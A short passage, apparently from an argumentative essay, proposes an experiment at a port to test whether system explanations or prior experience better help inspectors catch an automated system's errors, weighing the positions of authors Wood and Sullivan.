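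All three authors argue from principles and examples, but the port could test much of the disagreement between Wood and Sullivan. It could recruit inspectors who have worked with the system for six months and others who have used only a similar one, and show explanations to half of each group. If Wood is right, the inspectors who have used the system would catch more of its errors even without explanations, and explanations would add little. If explanations helped both groups catch more errors, including unfamiliar ones, Sullivan's case for prioritizing explanations would be stronger.
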